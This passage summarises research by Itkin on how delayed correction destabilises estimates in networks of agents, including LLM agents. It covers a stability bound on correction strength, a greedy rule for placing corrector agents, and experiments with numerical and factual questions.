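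The estimate settles only if b is below 2 · sin(π / (4d + 2)). A slower check has to make gentler corrections because this limit falls from 2 without a delay to 1 with a delay of one round, about 0.62 with two rounds and 0.28 with five.

In the full model, agents also move towards their neighbours' estimates, and some agents, the correctors, always hold the true value. The correctors can steady the other agents, and in a typical case with a delay of two rounds, they raise the limit on b from about 0.62 to 0.78. But if messages between agents arrive as late as the corrections do, the neighbours' influence counts towards the same limit and leaves less room for correction.

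If a faulty agent constantly pushes the others away from the truth, their estimates remain wrong even after they settle. Stronger correction reduces this error but brings the system closer to instability.

The model can also be used to decide where to place a limited number of correctors. The proposed rule adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that would most reduce a measure of the network's overall exposure to errors, and recalculates the reductions after each choice. This achieves at least 63 percent of the greatest possible reduction in that measure.

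Itkin tried the rule on three groups of five agents, connected in a row by single links. Without correctors, the measure was 9.1. Eight correctors placed by the rule reduced it to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most connections. A corrector adds less if another one already covers its neighbours, so choosing the best-connected agents can waste some correctors. But random placement did almost as well as the rule, and Itkin hasn't tested placement with language-model agents.

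Language-model agents can reproduce the swings in an artificial setting. In an experiment with eight numerical questions, a program that knew the right answers calculated corrections with b = 0.5 and told the agents to follow them. When the corrections were five rounds late, the agents' estimates swung above and below the right answer in 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. Without a delay, this happened in at most 4 percent. Because the program supplied the corrections, the experiment shows that agents can pass on an unstable correction, but it doesn't test whether ordinary checking produces one.

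There is less reason to expect such swings when agents exchange facts, because a reviewer that replaces a wrong name with the right one can't overshoot. In a simple version of the model where the error can't fall below zero, delayed correction removes the error unless something keeps adding to it, in which case the error can still fluctuate.

A larger experiment used 400 factual questions and a Qwen model, with three agents that could change their answers and four that always gave wrong ones. The checker responded either to the latest answers or to answers from five rounds earlier. The share of answers that matched the reference was slightly higher with the delay (61.2% versus 59.8% on one set of questions and 79.1% versus 78.1% on the other), but both differences could be due to chance. Itkin couldn't determine whether the delay made wrong answers fluctuate more, mainly because the agents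 often declined to answer. The checker was active in both conditions, so the experiment measures the effect of the delay but not how much the corrections helped.
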